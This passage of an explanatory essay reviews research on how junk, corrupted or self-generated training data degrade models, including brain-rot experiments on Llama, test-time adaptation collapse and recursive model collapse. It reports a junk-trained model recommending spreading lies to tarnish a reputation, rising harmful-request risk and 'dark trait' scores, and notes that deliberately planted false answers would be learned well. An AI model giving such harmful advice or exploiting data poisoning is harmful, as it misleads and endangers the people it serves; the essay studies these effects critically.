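| C4 web pages | 66.6 | 90.3 | 75.2 |
| Random Twitter posts | 66.8 | 76.4 | 83.1 |
| Engagement junk | 57.2 | 71.0 | 88.8 |

Training on clean web pages from C4 lowered Llama's reasoning score by 10.6 points, more than half the loss from engagement junk. Llama scored slightly higher, 67.7, after training on semantic junk, which consists of posts full of clickbait and conspiracy theories. Semantic junk therefore looks harmful to reasoning when compared with high-quality posts, which for some reason hardly affected this score, but not when compared with C4. Engagement junk did worse than every alternative, by at least 9.4 points.

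Training on C4 did little damage to performance on long texts, but training on random Twitter posts lowered the score by 17.5 points, compared with 22.9 for engagement junk. Popularity can't explain much of the 17.5-point drop, because fewer than 3% of the posts in the collection had more than 500 reactions. Short length is a more likely cause, since half of the posts had 30 tokens or fewer. A model that trains on fragments gets no practice in connecting details thousands of tokens apart, however good the fragments are. The largest loss on any RULER task was in tracking variables through a text, where the control scored 86.3 and the copy trained on junk scored 22.4.

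Xing and colleagues tried to separate length from popularity by selecting posts on one feature at a time:

| How they selected posts | Reasoning, control | Reasoning, junk | Long texts, control | Long texts, junk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 75.2 | 65.2 | 90.1 | 73.2 |
| Popularity only | 70.7 | 54.1 | 83.9 | 70.2 |
| Both (engagement definition) | 72.1 | 57.2 | 89.7 | 71.0 |

Short posts harmed performance on long texts nearly as much as posts that were both short and popular. Popular posts of any length did the most harm to reasoning. This is surprising because the model sees only the words of a post, not the number of likes, so popular posts must differ in their wording.

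An analysis of the text found that engagement junk was angrier and more negative than the control posts and had more first-person pronouns. Xing and colleagues treat these features as possible causes of the damage, because they did not train models on posts that differed only in anger or tone. The junk was no more repetitive than the controls, since 5.1% of its posts were exact duplicates, compared with 14.1% of the controls, and its vocabulary was about as varied.

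### Skipped reasoning

The junk-trained Llama often answered science questions without reasoning first, even when prompted to think step by step. GPT-4o mini sorted the wrong answers by type of failure and labeled 84% of those from the copy trained on engagement junk as having no reasoning. However, the figure was above 70% for every model in that comparison.

A copy trained on posts selected only for shortness skipped the reasoning less often. It got 402 of the 1,172 questions wrong and skipped the reasoning in 29.8% of those, or about 120. For the copy trained on short, popular posts, a second classification found 501 errors, with the reasoning skipped in 74.8% of them, or about 375.

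A count of errors can't establish that skipped reasoning caused them, because the model may also have skipped its reasoning on questions it got right. Comparing scores with and without reasoning gives better evidence. When the models chose an answer without reasoning, the junk copy scored 41.6 and the control 46.2, a gap of 4.6 points. Asking for reasoning raised the control's score by 25.9 points but the junk copy's by only 15.6. The junk data seems to have reduced Llama's benefit from reasoning more than its knowledge of science.

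If the problem is only a bad habit, a prompt might correct it. Xing and colleagues had the junk-trained Llama criticise and revise its own answers, and it skipped less reasoning but made more errors. When GPT-4o mini wrote the criticism instead, after six rounds the Llama skipped reasoning about as often as the original model, and many of its answers became correct. But GPT-4o mini also pointed out mistakes in facts and logic, so some of the improvement came from GPT-4o mini's own ability.

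### Does more training repair the damage?

Xing and colleagues then tried to train the damage away. They increased the instruction fine-tuning from 5,000 examples to 50,000, with 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk, and separately tried up to 2.4 million tokens of C4. Instruction fine-tuning helped more, but the best repaired models still fell short of the original:

| Test | Gap after junk | Gap after the best repair |
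|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 20.0 | 17.3 |
| Long texts | 22.9 | 9.0 |
| Risk on harmful requests | 27.4 | 17.4 |

They conclude that the damage is deeply internalised. The reasoning score fits this conclusion because it hardly recovered, but the score on long texts regained most of what it had lost. The repair data also seem poorly suited to reasoning. C4 by itself lowers the reasoning score, and the instruction examples came from Alpaca, a general collection in which many answers are only a sentence or two long. Such short answers won't teach a model that has stopped writing out its reasoning to do so again.

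A fairer test would be to retrain Llama briefly on worked solutions to other science questions. Zheng and colleagues used this approach to show that their model still had nearly all the facts it seemed to have forgotten. If a few hundred worked solutions restored Llama's score, that would show it had kept the skill despite being trained on junk text.

Instruction fine-tuning had already removed a large part of the apparent damage before the main tests. Without it, the junk copy scored 29.6 on long texts and the control scored 80.7. With it, they scored 71.8 and 90.9, so the gap shrank from 51 points to 19. This means much of the junk copy's apparent difficulty reading long texts came from difficulty following instructions.

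The damage also depended on the learning rate. At a tenth of the usual rate, the gap between junk and control on long texts was only 4.3 points, although the model learned the posts less well. At ten times the usual rate, even the control fell to 40.3, and the junk copy to 11.6. Öncel and colleagues likewise found that a high rate made good web pages harmful.

Most of the damage came early. After a single pass through the posts, the junk copy scored 72.3 on long texts, compared with 91.7 for the control. Xing and colleagues take this as evidence against ordinary forgetting, but forgetting was just as quick in Zheng and colleagues' experiment with invented people.

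### Safety and personality

The results on safety depend even less on quality. In Llama, high-quality posts raised the risk score almost as much as semantic junk did. In Qwen3 4B, high-quality posts raised it from 23.2 to 33.8, while semantic junk raised it only to 26.2. Texas A&M Stories gives an example from the Llama tests in which a model was asked the best way to tarnish somebody's reputation. The model declined to answer before training on junk, but afterwards recommended spreading lies and gossip. The article doesn't give the control's answer, so the example can't show that junk was responsible.

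Xing and colleagues also report that junk brought out "dark traits", which they measured with a multiple-choice test about what the model would do in various situations. Llama's psychopathy score rose from 2.2 to 75.7 after training on engagement junk, but also to 39.7 after training on the control posts. Qwen2.5 7B's score went from 0.5 to 1.1. Even in Llama the effect was erratic. Its score was 9.3 after training on a mixture with 80% semantic junk, compared with 25.8 after training on high-quality posts.

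### Corrupted answers in fine-tuning

Real posts differ in many ways at once, so researchers can control what is wrong with the data more precisely by spoiling good examples. In *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025) took 11,265 questions and answers and changed only the answers, in one of four ways: they spelled them backwards, reversed the order of the words, swapped in the answer to another question, or had a language model write an answer that contradicted what the question asked for. They then fine-tuned 23 models, ranging from 270 million to 4 billion parameters, on data in which 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the answers were spoiled.

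Backwards spelling did by far the most damage. When only a quarter of the training answers were spelled backwards, average accuracy on new questions fell almost to zero, compared with about 45% when the same share had reversed word order and about 80% when the same share was irrelevant. Irrelevant answers reduced accuracy to zero only when they made up all the training data. With false answers, accuracy stayed at around 25% even when their share was high, and the models' grammar remained nearly perfect.

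These drops do not show that the models lost their knowledge. At a dose of 25%, nearly all the answers already followed the reversed pattern, even though a model that matched its training data would reverse only about a quarter of them. Scaria and colleagues put the answers back in normal order before marking them, but writing backwards is hard for a model that works with pieces of words, and it may know an answer that it can't spell in reverse.

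False answers are more worrying because they look normal. In the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families, larger models learned to imitate them better than smaller ones did. Phi-4 Mini, which started with the highest accuracy (96.6%), was among the models that lost the most accuracy. Scaria and colleagues call this a "capability curse", meaning that a model that learns well from examples also learns well from bad ones. The effect would also help anyone who planted false answers on purpose.

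Scaria and colleagues compared the fine-tuned models only with the untouched originals, not with copies fine-tuned on the clean answers. Fine-tuning itself may therefore explain some of the smaller drops, though it could hardly explain a fall to zero.

### Junk mixed into pretraining

Developers usually filter web text heavily before pretraining. DCLM-Baseline, a well-known filtered dataset, keeps about 1% of the original crawl. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether this filtering is necessary when a developer has plenty of computing power but limited text.

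The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter kept about half of the tokens, and the strictest kept 2.1%. They trained new models of different sizes on each version for different lengths of time, and measured how well each model predicted clean text by its average loss on three datasets: C4, educational web pages, and synthetic textbooks.

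Small models and short training runs did best with filtered text, but models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did best with the unfiltered sample. The 1-billion-parameter model reached the lowest loss (3.37) with unfiltered text. A 15-million-parameter model seemed unlikely ever to do as well with unfiltered text as it did with four of the filtered versions.

The result depends on how little text the filters leave. RefinedWeb, one of the stricter filters, keeps 13% of the sample, or about 87 million tokens. A training run of 11 billion tokens goes through that text about 126 times, compared with about 16 times for the unfiltered sample. A model learns less from each repetition, so new text of mixed quality can become more useful than another pass over good text. Scarcity doesn't seem to explain everything, however, because the unfiltered sample still did better when Mohri and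 colleagues gave the strictest filter 100 million tokens to work with, more than RefinedWeb had.

The researchers also added junk of their own, either random strings of letters or extra web pages with the words in random order. Every addition hurt a small model. At 330 million parameters, the models trained with added shuffled pages overtook the model trained without them after about 11 billion tokens, except when the shuffled pages outnumbered the original text by eight to one. Random strings did little harm to large models, and a small amount helped slightly.

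A model can gain from shuffled pages because they still contain information about which words are related. Mohri and colleagues give the example of a sentence about Paris being the capital of France. After shuffling, "Paris" and "France" are still close together, so the model can learn that they are related. The shuffled pages also added text that the comparison model never saw. The experiment therefore shows that adding a damaged page can be better than leaving it out, but it doesn't show that the damage itself helps.

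### Why a larger model might tolerate junk

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model to explain why size matters. A linear model of rank r can hold r independent patterns. Suppose the data come from several tasks, some useful and some junk, and that inputs from different tasks don't overlap. The lowest average error the model can reach is then

error = σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + σ²_ρ + noise

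where ρ is the number of patterns in the data and σ₁, σ₂, … measure their strength, from strongest to weakest. The model keeps the r strongest patterns and gives up the rest.

Suppose the data contains a useful pattern with σ² = 1 and a junk pattern with σ² = 4, which is larger because most of the data is junk. A rank-1 model lowers its average error most by learning the junk pattern, so it never learns the useful one. A rank-2 model learns both, so the junk doesn't harm its performance on the useful pattern.

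This result depends largely on the assumption that the inputs don't overlap. As in the network with two weights, overlap between inputs lets new training disturb old answers. Real junk shares words and grammar with good text, so a real model can't keep them entirely apart. The formula also describes the best solution after training on everything together, so it doesn't cover a finished model that then trains on junk alone.

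Larger samples required more training before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens but ten passes through one of 10 billion. Extrapolating this trend to a crawl of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that unfiltered text would outperform RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the figure they cite for the largest pretraining runs. They expect filtering to remain important as long as computing power is scarce.

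### What random errors cost

Experiments with random errors show more exactly what junk does. In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from scratch, with random tokens replacing up to half of those it had to predict. They trained for longer to keep the amount of correct data the same. With half the tokens corrupted, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

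Peng and Jin call this a modest increase, but in terms of perplexity it is a doubling, from about 18 to 36. Nearly all of it, though, is what we would expect from a model that had learned the language well and the noise too. If half of the targets are random, the best prediction for a token with true probability p is

p′ = 0.5p + 0.5/V

where V is the size of the vocabulary, about 50,000 tokens. The second term is tiny, so the model gives each likely token about half the probability it deserves. This raises the loss by about ln 2, or 0.69, and the actual increase was 0.72. The order of the likely tokens stays the same, so the model's best guess would usually be as good as before. The comparison isn't perfect, because training with half the tokens corrupted was unstable, and Peng and Jin had to use batches 12 times larger with proportionally fewer updates.

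Peng and Jin's image classifiers fit the same explanation, as long as there was enough correct data. With half the labels wrong, accuracy on the full ImageNet collection (1.28 million pictures in 1,000 categories) rose from 73.8% to 74.8%. The wrong labels were spread over 999 categories, so the correct label was still by far the most common for each kind of picture. They attribute the slight gain to the longer training. On a 100-category subset, accuracy fell from 64.5% to 45.9%.

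A scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and its data, puts a price on corrupted text. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, added data quality to an existing law:

L = A/N^α + B/(D^β Q^γ) + E

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and Q is the share of clean samples. The other letters are constants the researchers fit to their results. For next-token prediction, they trained small models on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens from C4. In up to half the samples, they replaced half the tokens with random ones.

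The fit gave β ≈ 0.396 and γ ≈ 0.401. Since D^β Q^γ equals (D × Q^(γ/β))^β, the effective amount of data depends on the ratio γ/β, which is about 1.01. With Q = 0.5, the effective amount is almost exactly half of D, so by this fit, corrupting a sample had about the same effect as leaving it out. Subramanyam and colleagues instead read the low value of γ as a sign that corrupted samples keep much of their value. In a similar experiment on translation, γ/β was about 0.69, so a half-corrupted dataset was equivalent to a clean one about 62% of its size.

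More data makes the whole middle term smaller, so corruption raises the loss by less. The fitted formula implies that corrupting half the samples raises the loss by about 0.31 with 100 million tokens and by 0.05 with 10 billion. Subramanyam and colleagues used only one model size for each task, so they did not test whether corruption harms larger models less.

### What could reconcile the results?

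The results conflict partly because the studies compared junk with different things. Xing and colleagues trained on equal amounts of junk and better text, so junk took the place of something better. Mohri and colleagues added junk to good text or left it in. Junk can be worse than good text and still be better than nothing, so both results can be true. But this doesn't explain why junk made Llama worse than it had been before that training.

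Model size can't explain that either. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, models with 330 million parameters were large enough to benefit from unfiltered text, and the Llama model in the brain-rot study has 8 billion. Size didn't predict the damage within the brain-rot study either, since Qwen3 4B lost less than the larger Llama. Experiments have shown that size matters when a model is trained from scratch, but there is no sign that it protects a finished model.

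More training also had opposite effects. In Mohri and colleagues' experiments, it turned unfiltered text from the worst choice into the best, but further passes over the junk posts alone made Llama slightly worse. A model trained on a mixture still gets good text, and the longer it trains, the more it can learn from both the good and the bad.

This suggests that the timing of the junk matters most. At the end of training, no good text is left to correct an update that disturbs an old skill. The brain-rot experiment used a minute amount of junk compared with the trillions of tokens in a modern model's pretraining, but it was all the model was trained on at that stage. The semantic mixtures indirectly support this explanation, since 20% of good posts prevented the loss. Mohri and colleagues also cite an argument by Li and colleagues that toxic text in pretraining can make toxic behaviour easier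 to remove later, so the same material might be useful early in training and harmful late. But none of these experiments moved the same junk from the beginning of training to the end while keeping everything else fixed, so the explanation is still a conjecture.

Another possibility is that junk does little harm when a model can recognise it. If a model can tell from the first few words that a page is shuffled, it can learn to continue shuffled pages one way and normal pages another. Mohri and colleagues found some evidence for this. The model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on the first token of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the page is shuffled.

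The two experiments with random tokens also fit this idea. Peng and Jin's model could not predict which targets would be random, so it had to lower its confidence everywhere. Subramanyam and colleagues confined the errors to some samples, in which half the tokens were random. If their models had been unable to distinguish these samples from clean ones, they would have assigned a quarter of their probability to random tokens in every text, and the loss would have risen by about 0.29 however much data they had. The fitted increase at 10 billion tokens is only 0.05, so the models must have learned to distinguish the two kinds of sample.

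Recognition could also explain why reversed answers were so harmful in fine-tuning while shuffled pages were so harmless in pretraining. Scaria and colleagues put backwards answers after ordinary questions, and the questions gave no sign of which kind of answer would follow. But these comparisons are between different models and kinds of noise. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same junk, with a label at the start of each junk text for only one copy.

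Mohri and colleagues draw the line between odd text and false text. They expect that a model will learn the wrong capital of France if it reads often enough that the capital is Copenhagen, because false sentences look just like true ones. They did not train a model on such text, but they did work out when a filter would help. Let P be the share of relevant training text that gives the right answer, and let R be the share of wrong text that the filter keeps, divided by the share of right text that it keeps. In their simplified model, filtering improves the loss by

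−ln[P + (1 − P) × R]

Suppose a filter keeps 80% of the right text and 20% of the wrong text, so R is 0.25. If half the text is right, filtering lowers the loss by 0.47. If 90% is right, filtering lowers it by only 0.08. A filter that removes the same share of right and wrong text (R = 1) doesn't change the loss, and one that removes a larger share of the right text raises it.

By this reasoning, unfiltered web text is safe only if most of its claims about a subject are true. Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for pages related to questions from a general knowledge test and had a language model judge them. In four subjects, including astronomy and medical genetics, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least 12 to one. They chose subjects with rare, easily searched keywords, so the balance may be worse for topics that attract rumours or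 propaganda.

The two main studies also measured different abilities. Mohri and colleagues mostly tested how well a model predicts clean text, along with a few easy benchmarks. They did no instruction fine-tuning, and their models read at most 1,024 tokens at a time, so they could not have detected a loss of step-by-step reasoning, of refusals or of the ability to search a text of 4,096 tokens. As Liao and colleagues found with names, a model can get better at predicting text on average and still lose something important. We can't be sure that models exposed to junk during pretraining avoid the damage until someone runs the brain-rot tests on them.

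## What happens when a system keeps learning from its own guesses?

Test-time adaptation lets a deployed classifier adjust to fog or a dirty lens without labelled examples, by using its own predictions to guide training. This also makes the method fragile, because errors in those predictions carry over into the training.

### One step of adaptation

One of the simplest and most influential methods is Tent, short for test entropy minimization. Kerssies, Kılıçkaya and Vanschoren (2022), in *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts*, describe how it works. When a batch of unlabelled images arrives, the network works out the average and spread of its internal signals for that batch, in place of the values it recorded during training. It then gives every label a probability for each image, and these are its answers. Its uncertainty about an image is the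 entropy

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

where p_c is the probability of label c. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and highest when the probability is spread evenly. Tent then adjusts the weights that scale and shift the internal signals, so that the average entropy of the batch falls. The changed network receives the next batch.

Entropy tends to rise as inputs become less like the training data, so lowering it may undo some of the harm that unfamiliar inputs cause. Kerssies and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on indoor images that misidentified all ten household objects when they appeared outdoors. Recalculating the signal statistics brought the number of correct answers to six, and Tent, which lowers entropy, brought it to seven. Compared with recalculation, Tent corrected two answers and introduced one new error. It also increased the classifier's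 confidence, including in its wrong answers.

### How a wrong guess takes over

Suppose a classifier has to tell stop signs from speed-limit signs. Its score for an image is z = ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the probability it gives to "stop". Adaptation can change only one number, a shift b that the classifier adds to every score. Each batch contains two stop signs with a score of 1, a clear speed-limit sign with a score of −1, and a foggy speed-limit sign that looks like a stop sign and also scores 1. At first the classifier gets three of the four right.

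To lower the entropy of one image, gradient descent pushes b by an amount proportional to

z × p × (1 − p)

Each image pushes the classifier towards the label it already prefers for that image. In the first batch every push is about 0.197, but three images push towards "stop" and one pushes the other way. Averaging the pushes and using a step size of 5 raises b to 0.49. A second batch of the same kind raises it to 1.18.

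| Probability of "stop" | Two stop signs | Foggy speed-limit sign | Clear speed-limit sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 73% | 73% | 27% |
| Second batch | 82% | 82% | 38% |
| Third batch | 90% | 90% | 55% |

By the third batch the classifier labels everything "stop", a failure called prediction collapse. Its accuracy has fallen from 75% to 50%, but the average entropy has improved from 0.58 to 0.42. No image now pushes the classifier towards "speed limit", so more updates of this kind only increase its confidence in "stop". A classifier that is certain of the same label for every image has an entropy of zero, the best possible value.

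If the classifier had given the foggy sign a score of −1, the four pushes would have cancelled out and b would have stayed at zero.

### What longer tests revealed

Early tests of adaptation were too short to show how often this happens. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC), with 7.5 million images per run, ten times as many as the usual test. They damaged ImageNet photographs in two artificial ways at once, such as blur and noise, slowly strengthening one while weakening the other. They kept the difficulty constant throughout each run, so a fall in accuracy had to come from the adaptation.

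These are some of their results for ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, as percentages of correct answers:

| Method | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recalculated signal statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb (ETA with regular resets) | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

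ETA is a version of Tent that skips predictions that are uncertain or resemble earlier ones. It had scored 43.8% on the older, shorter test, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model, and showed no sign of trouble. As a safeguard, CoTTA restores a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every step, but it still did worse than the unadapted model.

EATA adds to ETA a penalty for moving the weights far from their original values. It was the only previously published method that learned from its own predictions and outperformed the unadapted ResNet-50 at all three levels. On a different kind of network, a vision transformer, it scored 38.5% on CCC-Medium, below the unadapted model's 42.0%. Recalculating the signal statistics was safe at every level, presumably because it starts again with each batch, so errors can't build up.

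RDumb restores the original weights every 1,000 steps, or 64,000 images. Resetting loses little accuracy, because ETA reached its best accuracy on a new kind of damage within about 12,500 images and then declined more slowly than it had improved. The interval hardly mattered on the images that Press and colleagues used to choose it, where intervals from 500 to 2,000 steps all gave accuracies between 46.0% and 46.7%.

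The weights also kept growing in size during adaptation, but they grew steeply only after accuracy had collapsed, so their size would be a poor warning sign.

### A slow teacher only delays the collapse

Many methods try to steady the process with two copies of the network. A "student" learns from the predictions of a "teacher", whose weights are a running average of the student's:

new teacher = β × old teacher + (1 − β) × student

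The usual value of β is 0.999. After n steps, the original weights make up βⁿ of the teacher, which is 37% after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from the student, so the student's mistakes gradually enter the predictions it learns from.

Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, repeated a standard sequence of damaged images 20 times. They trained the student only to agree with the teacher, using the loss from CoTTA without its other safeguards. Accuracy averaged 27.3% over one pass but 7.9% over all 20, below the 18.0% of the unadapted model. When the teacher was frozen at its original weights, accuracy averaged 28.8% over one pass and 31.3% over all 20. A frozen teacher still makes mistakes, but its mistakes don't get worse when the student's do.

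A slower teacher (β = 0.9999) did better than the frozen one over 20 repetitions of the full CoTTA method, but far worse over 100. So a good result on a long test may only mean that the test ended before the system collapsed.

### Resetting only when predictions bunch together

Regular resets also discard useful adjustments, and they may come too early or too late. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, use an alarm instead. For batch t, they average the network's scores for each label and convert the averages into probabilities p̂. The prediction concentration is

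C_t = Σ_c p̂_c log p̂_c

C is lowest when the predictions are spread evenly over the labels and reaches zero when they all fall on one. In the road sign example, the lowest possible value is −0.69, and C rises from −0.66 in the first batch to −0.43 in the third. A reset occurs when C_t exceeds its running average.

The alarm doesn't require correct labels, but it tracked accuracy when Lim and colleagues ran ETA on CCC-Hard. Accuracy tended to be lower when concentration was higher, with a correlation of −0.88.

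They reset only part of the network, starting from the output, because earlier research found that damage from wrong labels appears there first. The share of layers they reset is

r_t = r₀ + λ(C_t − C̄_{t−1})

where C̄ is the running average, and r₀ and λ are constants. The further the concentration rises above normal, the more layers return to their original weights. If r_t is 0.5 in a network with 15 layers, the last eight go back.

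Lim and colleagues added their scheme to ROID, a method that already blends the adapted weights with the original ones. On CCC-Hard, ROID's accuracy was 12.5% by itself, 15.4% with RDumb's regular resets and 22.2% with the new scheme. The paper reports a 44% relative improvement over the next best method, which is a gain of 6.8 percentage points. On CCC-Easy, the new scheme beat ROID alone by only 1.5 points. The full scheme also protects weights that mattered for earlier inputs. Still, on one CCC-Hard run, replacing the alarm with a fixed schedule cut accuracy from 21.4% to 17.2%, and resetting every layer cut it to 16.0%.

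The alarm can't distinguish a collapsing classifier from one that is correctly labeling a long run of inputs from the same class, such as stop signs. Lim and colleagues argue that false alarms do little harm, since training on such a lopsided batch would also bias the network. In one of their tests, a lower threshold produced more false alarms and better accuracy.

An older alternative is to monitor the inputs. Niloy, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Restoration of Source Knowledge in Continual Test Time Adaptation*, reset the model when the statistics of incoming images suddenly change, as they might when fog sets in. This method would miss a collapse that happens while conditions stay the same, such as during weeks of steady fog.

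### Can a reset do harm?

How well a reset works depends on the model it restores. On CCC-Hard, the original ResNet-50 is almost always wrong, yet many methods keep pulling the adapted weights towards it. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls this "blind anchoring" and reports a case in which resets made results worse. With a vision transformer on CCC-Hard, ROID scored 24.0% without resets, 23.5% with regular resets and 16.0% with the reset scheme from Lim and colleagues.

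A poor original model can't be the whole explanation, because the unadapted transformer scored 13.4%, far better than ResNet-50's 1.3%, yet the same scheme improved ROID by 1.5 points on ResNet-50. The paper suggests that suddenly restoring some of a transformer's weights may harm its performance, but the experiments don't establish this.

The result also conflicts with Lim and colleagues' finding that their scheme raised ROID's accuracy from 14.3% to 28.1% on the same kind of transformer and benchmark. The length of the streams may explain the difference. The newer experiment used 50,000 images per stream, less than 1% of a full CCC run. ROID may not have had time to collapse, in which case resets would have discarded good adjustments with no collapse to prevent.

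The proposed remedy is to rely less on the original model when its predictions have high entropy. This change accounted for only about 0.04 points of the 1.05-point gain over ROID with the reset scheme on ResNet-50. The rest came from added stabilisers, such as averaging predictions for an image and its mirror image. Entropy also can't reveal when the original model is confidently wrong.

### When each model trains on the last one's output

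A similar loop can occur across a series of models if each one trains on text or images that the previous one generated. This can cause recursive degradation, in which rare cases and variety disappear over successive models. Researchers usually call this "model collapse", a name they also use for prediction collapse.

Chance alone is enough to cause it. Suppose that one story in a collection of 1,000 is about a beekeeper. A model learns the collection perfectly and writes 1,000 new stories, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being about a beekeeper. The probability that none of them is comes from

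(1 − q)^M

where q is the share of such stories and M is the number written. Here it is 0.999^1000, or 37%. If the next model trains only on the new stories and there is no beekeeper among them, it has no way to learn that such stories exist, and neither do its successors. After ten generations, the chance that beekeepers have disappeared is about 84%. A subject that makes up 5% of the stories is in almost no danger of disappearing in a single generation.

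In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. They attribute collapse mainly to finite sampling, but also to errors from networks that can't represent the data exactly or are imperfectly trained.

"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment with OPT-125m, a small language model. The model was fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles and then used to continue passages from them. Each new generation was trained on the previous generation's continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about architecture, though with muddled dates. The fifth generation produced a list of languages, and the ninth produced a list of jackrabbits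 with tails of different colours.

Later generations produced more text that was highly probable under the original model, along with some that the original model would almost never have produced. The models therefore lost variety and made new errors. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

Generating the text with beam search probably sped up the loss. Beam search looks for the most probable continuation, so rare phrasings were less likely to appear than they would be in a random sample.

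### Does keeping the original data prevent it?

The main reply to these findings is that new data rarely replace old data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained series of language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When they replaced the previous set of stories with each model's output, the loss on test stories rose with every generation. When they added the new stories to the old ones, the loss stayed level or fell. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so keeping the original data helped even though people hadn't written it.

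Accumulation also gives later models more data. To check whether this explained the result, Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained other models on equally large datasets that contained only the latest model's stories. These models still got worse, but more slowly.

In a simple linear model, the rate at which error builds up depends on how each round's dataset is assembled. One unit is the error that a single round of training on generated data adds when the dataset keeps its original size. If each dataset replaces the last, every round adds one unit, so the total after ten rounds is 10. If the datasets grow but contain only new synthetic data, round i adds 1/i units, and the total after ten rounds is about 2.9 and keeps rising slowly. If all the data accumulate, round i adds at most 1/i² units, so the total is at most 1.55 after ten rounds and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64.

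Training can still harm a model when there is a limit on the error. In experiments with generated faces, accumulation greatly slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which a model trained on the accumulated mixture ended up worse than one trained only on real data.

### How much outside data is enough?

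In the theoretical paper *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) studied simple statistical models that repeatedly learn from their own samples. For some of these models, adding a single outside data point in each round was enough to prevent collapse, even with an unlimited number of generated points. As the number of generated points grows, the random error in each round and the influence of the outside point both shrink, and the balance between them stays the same.

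When the work appeared in Physical Review Letters, King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) said one data point could prevent collapse "in all cases". According to the more cautious preprint, the benefit depends on the model and on where the outside data come from. The team has found a similar effect in one simple type of neural network but has not yet tested large ones.

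A model can also avoid complete collapse and still learn nothing useful. Suppose that each round, a model estimates how often a fair coin lands heads from a huge number of its own simulated tosses and one real toss. The formula in *Lost in Retraining* implies that, after many rounds, the estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, even though the model never gets stuck predicting only heads or only tails. With 50 real tosses per round, the estimate would usually stay between 0.4 and 0.6.

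Rare cases need much more real data. If an event happens once in 1,000 times and the model gets one real observation per round, the same formula implies that about 98% of the time the model will estimate the event's probability at less than a tenth of its true value. One real observation per round would therefore barely help the beekeeper.

Some theories call for more outside data when a model learns from its own output. *Heat Death of Generative Models in Closed-Loop Learning* (Marchi, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) showed that adjusting the randomness of a model's output eventually makes the model degenerate unless enough external data enter in every round. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) derives a minimum ratio of human to synthetic data that keeps successive models within a limited range. The safe share of synthetic data depends on the task, according to *Reviewing Model Collapse and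 Countermeasures* (2026), so no single percentage is likely to suit every system.

A developer could instead estimate the risk for a particular system. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) proposes measuring one generation and calculating the chance of losing a rare case within a chosen number of further generations. The method assumes that each new model trains on fixed amounts of fresh real data and of the previous model's output.

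### Two different kinds of collapse

Prediction collapse damages the weights of a single network, and the damage carries over from batch to batch. A developer can undo it by restoring a saved copy of the original weights. Recursive degradation can happen even if every model starts from new random weights, as in the experiments by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because the damage is in the data. To train a new model afterward, a developer needs the original data or new data from outside the loop.

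Tent rewards confidence, so it pushes the classifier towards whichever label already has the highest probability. Sampling doesn't favour any kind of story, so on average the beekeeper's share stays the same from one generation to the next. Jangjoo and colleagues show that in a model of this kind, the chance that a case eventually makes up all the data equals its original share. So in one series of models out of 1,000, every story would end up being about a beekeeper.

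### Language models that train on their own output

A language model that writes its own training data can go wrong in different ways, depending on where its corrections come from. Reinforcement learning that protects old skills also trains a model on its own answers, but the rewards come from outside the model, for example from a program that checks the solution.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains what limits the gains of a model that repeatedly generates data and trains on them, with no new human data, fixed checker or feedback from the world. Everything in this loop comes from the model itself and from chance, so the loop can't systematically add to what the model knows about the world. This limit doesn't prove that the model must get worse.

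The paper also describes a language model that did get worse. It judged other outputs by standards it had to work out from each conversation, with no outside standard to check them against. Its judgments deteriorated as training went on, even though the outputs it judged stayed the same. Each critique looked reasonable by itself, so nothing inside the loop revealed the decline. Testing the model on a fixed set of examples scored by people would have exposed it.

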